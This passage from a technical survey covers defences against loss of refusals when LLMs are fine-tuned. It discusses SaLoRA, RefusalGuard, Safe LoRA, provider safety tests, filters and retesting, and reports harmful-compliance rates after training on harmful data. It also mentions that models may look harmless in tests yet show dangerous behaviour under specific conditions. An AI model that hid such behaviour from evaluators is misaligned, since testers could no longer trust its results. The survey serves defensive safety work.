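SaLoRA prevented most of the damage, and it made Mistral safer than it was before fine-tuning. But the test requests came from the same collection as the requests used to compute C, which probably improved the results. Requests from a different collection would better test how far the protection extends.

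SaLoRA seemed to lose little accuracy on commonsense questions compared with LoRA, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak. Llama-2-7B averaged 62.3% on eight commonsense tests with SaLoRA at rank 32, against 60.5% with LoRA. The whole advantage came from HellaSwag, where LoRA scored only 31.1% and guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%. The two methods were about equal on the other seven tests.

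The May 2026 tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* are an independent check on small, newer models. In the harmless condition, the models trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples. In the harmful condition, 250 examples in the training mix, or 5%, were harmful. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model and training data | Original model | LoRA | SaLoRA |
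|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmless data | 82 | 95 | 99 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmless data | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 5% harmful data | 82 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B, 5% harmful data | 100 | 6 | 12 |

With harmless data, SaLoRA had almost nothing to repair, because ordinary LoRA made neither model comply with more than one additional harmful request. With 5% harmful data, SaLoRA helped only slightly, and the models still complied with 84 to 88% of harmful requests. Harmful examples directly train the model to comply, apparently through changes outside the protected directions. Wei's team saw something similar when they froze the weights that mattered most for safety. SaLoRA can't replace data screening, which is much better suited to removing the 250 harmful examples.

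### RefusalGuard

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use a penalty instead of a ban. Their method doesn't train LoRA matrices. It uses a related technique called ReFT, which leaves all the weights frozen and trains small corrections to the lists of numbers passing between layers. If h is one of these lists and h̃ is its corrected version, the training loss is:

task loss + λ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

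P keeps only the part of the correction that lies along a few directions linked to refusal in the original model. The penalty is the squared size of that part, averaged over the corrected positions and summed over the chosen layers. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). A correction of (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along it, so the penalty is 0.36λ. A correction of (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so its penalty is zero. Training can still make the first correction if it improves task performance enough, whereas SaLoRA would remove the forbidden part no matter how much it helped.

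The table shows the results of training on harmless data. Harmful compliance is for AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Base model and training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
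| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, school mathematics | 42.0% | 5.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |

RefusalGuard lowered accuracy by about two points on Llama and nearly four on Gemma. In a harsher test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. The model complied with 70.5% of AdvBench requests after LoRA training and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. However, its accuracy on school mathematics was 76.0% with LoRA and 67.0% with RefusalGuard.

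Raising λ gradually lowers both compliance and usefulness. In a separate series of tests on the same model, compliance was 41% with no penalty, 12% with λ at 0.1 and 7% with λ at 0.5, while the usefulness scores were 78.1%, 77.2% and 74.9%, respectively. These comparisons are fairer than those with LoRA because only the penalty changed.

The exact figures are open to doubt. Cao's and Vishnubhotla's teams found almost no loss of refusals when they trained the same Llama model on the same kind of mathematics, so the 36% for LoRA is surprising. The safety scores also conflict. After training on ten harmful examples, the RefusalGuard version of Llama reportedly refused 99% of AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its responses received the highest or nearly the highest rating for harm, which a refusal shouldn't get. Independent tests would help, preferably with the penalty added to ordinary LoRA training.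 As it stands, the method isn't an option for a customer whose service trains and runs only LoRA adapters.

### Correcting a finished adapter with Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no safety examples and no further training. It compares two versions of the provider's model to estimate which changes to the weights belong to safety training. For each adapted matrix:

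V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

W_aligned is the matrix in the safety-trained model and W_pretrained is the same matrix in the pretrained-only one. The method then builds a matrix C from V and multiplies the adapter's update, ΔW = (α/r)BA, by it. An exact projection onto the output directions in V would use:

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If V is square and has full rank, this C is just the identity matrix and changes nothing. Safe LoRA therefore uses a faster approximation, in which ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries:

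C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

This version favours the directions that the provider's training changed most and shrinks the others. For each matrix separately, the method then calculates the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW, and replaces ΔW with CΔW only if the similarity is below a chosen threshold. Since C(BA) equals (CB)A, the corrected adapter has the same rank and file size as the old one.

For example, suppose V has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which gives C the same rows. If the adapter's update ΔW has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), then CΔW has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), and the similarity between the two is 9/(3 × 5), or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, Safe LoRA would replace the update with CΔW, discarding the 4. With a threshold of 0.5, it would leave the update unchanged.

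The similarity doesn't depend on the sign of the update, so an update of −V, which would undo the provider's training in that matrix, gets the same score as +V and is just as likely to pass. The method may therefore work mainly by shrinking the adapter's changes in directions that the provider's training barely changed. V also includes everything else the provider taught the model after pretraining, such as following instructions, so it doesn't measure safety alone.

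Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide the best independent test. They used the four models and four tasks described earlier and evaluated the most accurate checkpoint for each method. The table gives some of their results as percentages. "Harmful" is the share of responses to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe.

| Base model and training data | LoRA, accuracy | LoRA, harmful | Safe LoRA, accuracy | Safe LoRA, harmful |
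|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 72.8 | 8.5 | 79.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 75.3 | 14.2 | 76.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

Across 16 combinations, Safe LoRA lowered accuracy in 11 and raised the harmful share in five, though some of these changes were tiny. Choosing the safest checkpoint instead of the most accurate one could reduce accuracy substantially. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, this choice reduced the harmful share to 2.5% but also cut accuracy to 49.7%, only slightly above the model's 45.9% without fine-tuning.

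Most of these LoRA models had lost little safety, so Safe LoRA had little to restore. There was more to restore in Li and colleagues' Alpaca tests, where Safe LoRA reduced the share of unsafe responses from 23.7% to 15.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 11.7% to 8.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. SaLoRA did much better in the same tests, but its developers ran them. They also point out that Safe LoRA is sensitive to its settings and that a customer can't use it without the pretrained-only model. The provider normally has that model, so a hosted service could apply the correction to every customer's adapter.

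*CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a gentler correction based on the same V. It keeps the part of the update that fully agrees with the estimated safety directions and weakens the other parts more the further they depart from those directions. This avoids having to either keep or replace a matrix's whole update, but it still relies on V as a measure of safety.

### Testing before deployment

Testing the finished model can catch a loss of refusals, whether the training data was harmful or harmless. Microsoft's service simulates conversations with each fine-tuned OpenAI model and checks the responses for the same four kinds of harmful content it looks for in the training data. If the share of harmful responses is too high in any category, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training. Microsoft runs the tests in a private workspace and keeps only the verdict. A customer who pauses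 a job also has to wait for safety tests before deploying the partly trained model.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test with 13 categories. Besides sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, the categories include instructions for illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each has its own threshold, and the customer can see which the model failed. The wider coverage is useful because refusals about fraud and malware weakened more than others in Qi's experiments. A model could become more willing to help with fraud without producing more of the violent, sexual or hateful content in Microsoft's list.

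Neither company's guide gives the thresholds, so a customer whose model passes doesn't know by how much. The tests can also change. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model had failed OpenAI's test after training on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed. The training examples asked the model to plan data analyses, which makes a real safety problem unlikely. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying.

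OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that the company tests all fine-tuned models, but it will have few new ones to test after it stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests, because its test categories can't cover every use. For example, a bank's assistant needs tests on fraud, and a children's tutor needs them on requests that would be acceptable from adults.

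Microsoft's *Risk and safety evaluators* describes tools that measure a model's defect rate, the percentage of its responses that contain unwanted content. A customer can run them on its own test requests or have an automated agent generate hostile ones. A customer that trains an open model can measure the same rate with public test sets and a classifier such as Llama Guard.

A short test can miss a rare failure. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of refusing all of 300 random ones. If a model refuses all 300, that is therefore good evidence that its compliance rate for requests of that kind is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) also warns that a model can look harmless in tests and reveal dangerous behaviour only under particular conditions. Since emergent misalignment appears in answers to innocent questions,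 the test should include those too.

### Filtering answers in use

Filters check what users send to a model and how it answers. They are separate programs, so fine-tuning the model can't weaken them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API, which scores text for unsafe content, or a filter the customer builds for its own application. Microsoft applies content filters to the models it hosts.

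Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes if most requests are harmless. Suppose a shop's AI assistant handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the fine-tuned model complies with 200 of those. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers would let 20 through. If it also wrongly blocked 0.5% of the harmless requests, it would block about 5,000 of them. A stricter filter would let fewer harmful answers through but block more harmless requests.

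Filters are also weak against harm that depends on context, such as bad investment advice, which may contain nothing that looks dangerous. A classifier can fail on text unlike its training data, as Llama Guard did when it labelled single-letter replies unsafe. For these reasons, a filter works best as a backup to a model that still refuses most harmful requests. Unlike correcting the adapter, adding a filter doesn't change how well the model performs the customer's task.

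### What a separate adapter allows

A provider that keeps adapters separate from the base model can act on one customer's changes without affecting anyone else's. It can work directly on the adapter's matrices, A and B, for example to measure how strong the update is in each layer or to apply Safe LoRA. If someone reports a serious problem, the provider can detach the adapter immediately and answer with the base model alone until someone trains a replacement.

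The provider can also weaken an adapter without removing it, by multiplying its contribution by a number s between 0 and 1:

h = W₀x + s(α/r)BAx

In the earlier example, the adapter reduced a refusal signal from 5 to 0. With s at 0.5, the signal would be 2.5, which might be enough to trigger a refusal. But halving s also halves every correction the adapter makes for the customer's task. In a full model, the effects don't shrink proportionally, because each layer's output passes through many others. The provider would have to test several values of s for both refusals and task accuracy, and may find none that gives enough of both.

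Once a customer has its own merged copy, the provider can't detach the adapter or reduce its strength remotely. If the copy runs on the customer's machines, the provider's filters don't cover it either. The copy also keeps the old base weights, so if the provider finds that a certain kind of request gets past the model's refusals and fixes this in the next version, the merged copy stays vulnerable.

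A customer with open weights can sometimes add the fix. If W₀ is the old base, W₁ the new one and W′ the merged matrix, then apart from rounding:

W′ + (W₁ − W₀) = W₁ + (α/r)BA

The result is the same as attaching the old adapter to the new base, so it has the same problems as direct reuse. It works only after a refresh, and the customer has to know which version of the base the adapter was merged into.

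A fine-tuned model may not receive every fix, even when the provider hosts it. OpenAI's fine-tuned models use dated versions of a base model, such as the 14 April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, so they don't benefit from safety training added to newer models. Fixing the version also means that the combination of base model and fine-tuning that OpenAI tested doesn't change. The provider can still improve the filters around the model or withdraw it.

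### Testing again after a merge or a base update

Safety depends on both the base and the adapter, so a test of one combination doesn't cover another. An adapter that left refusals intact on an old base might cancel a different signal on a new one. The provider may also have changed how the new base refuses.

Gu's, Khan's, Chen's and Xu's teams measured the task performance of reused and migrated adapters, but not refusals. There doesn't seem to be a published study that attaches the same old adapters to an updated base and compares harmful compliance before and after. The closest evidence comes from training new adapters on the same data for different bases. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' science results above, Safe LoRA reduced the harmful share in Qwen3-4B but raised it in Qwen3-8B, even though the two models belong to the same family and had the same training data. A safeguard that worked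 with one base may therefore not work with the next.

OpenAI's *Model optimization* warns that behaviour changes between versions of a model and advises developers to keep measuring it even without fine-tuning. The three-way comparison suggested earlier for task performance also works for safety, as long as every combination is tested with the same harmful requests and scored by the same judge. If the new base complies more often by itself, the provider's update is at least partly responsible. If it refuses by itself but complies once the adapter is attached, the adapter is the problem, and retraining with safety examples may help.

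Merging an adapter into the base model introduces rounding, so the merged model needs another safety test even if the base stays the same. Combining several adapters adds another risk. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that a fault in one adapter can carry over to the merged model while accuracy on the other adapter's task changes by only about a point. A customer who checks only task accuracy would miss the fault.

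Repeating these tests on 2,000 adapters after an update would probably take far less than the 8,000 GPU-hours that Xu's team estimated for retraining that many. Testing each adapter with 300 harmful requests would produce 600,000 answers, or about 120 million tokens at 200 tokens per answer. The provider can batch these requests across adapters on one shared base. Reviewing the results would take longer, since a person has to decide which failures are real and whether to weaken, retrain or withdraw each adapter.
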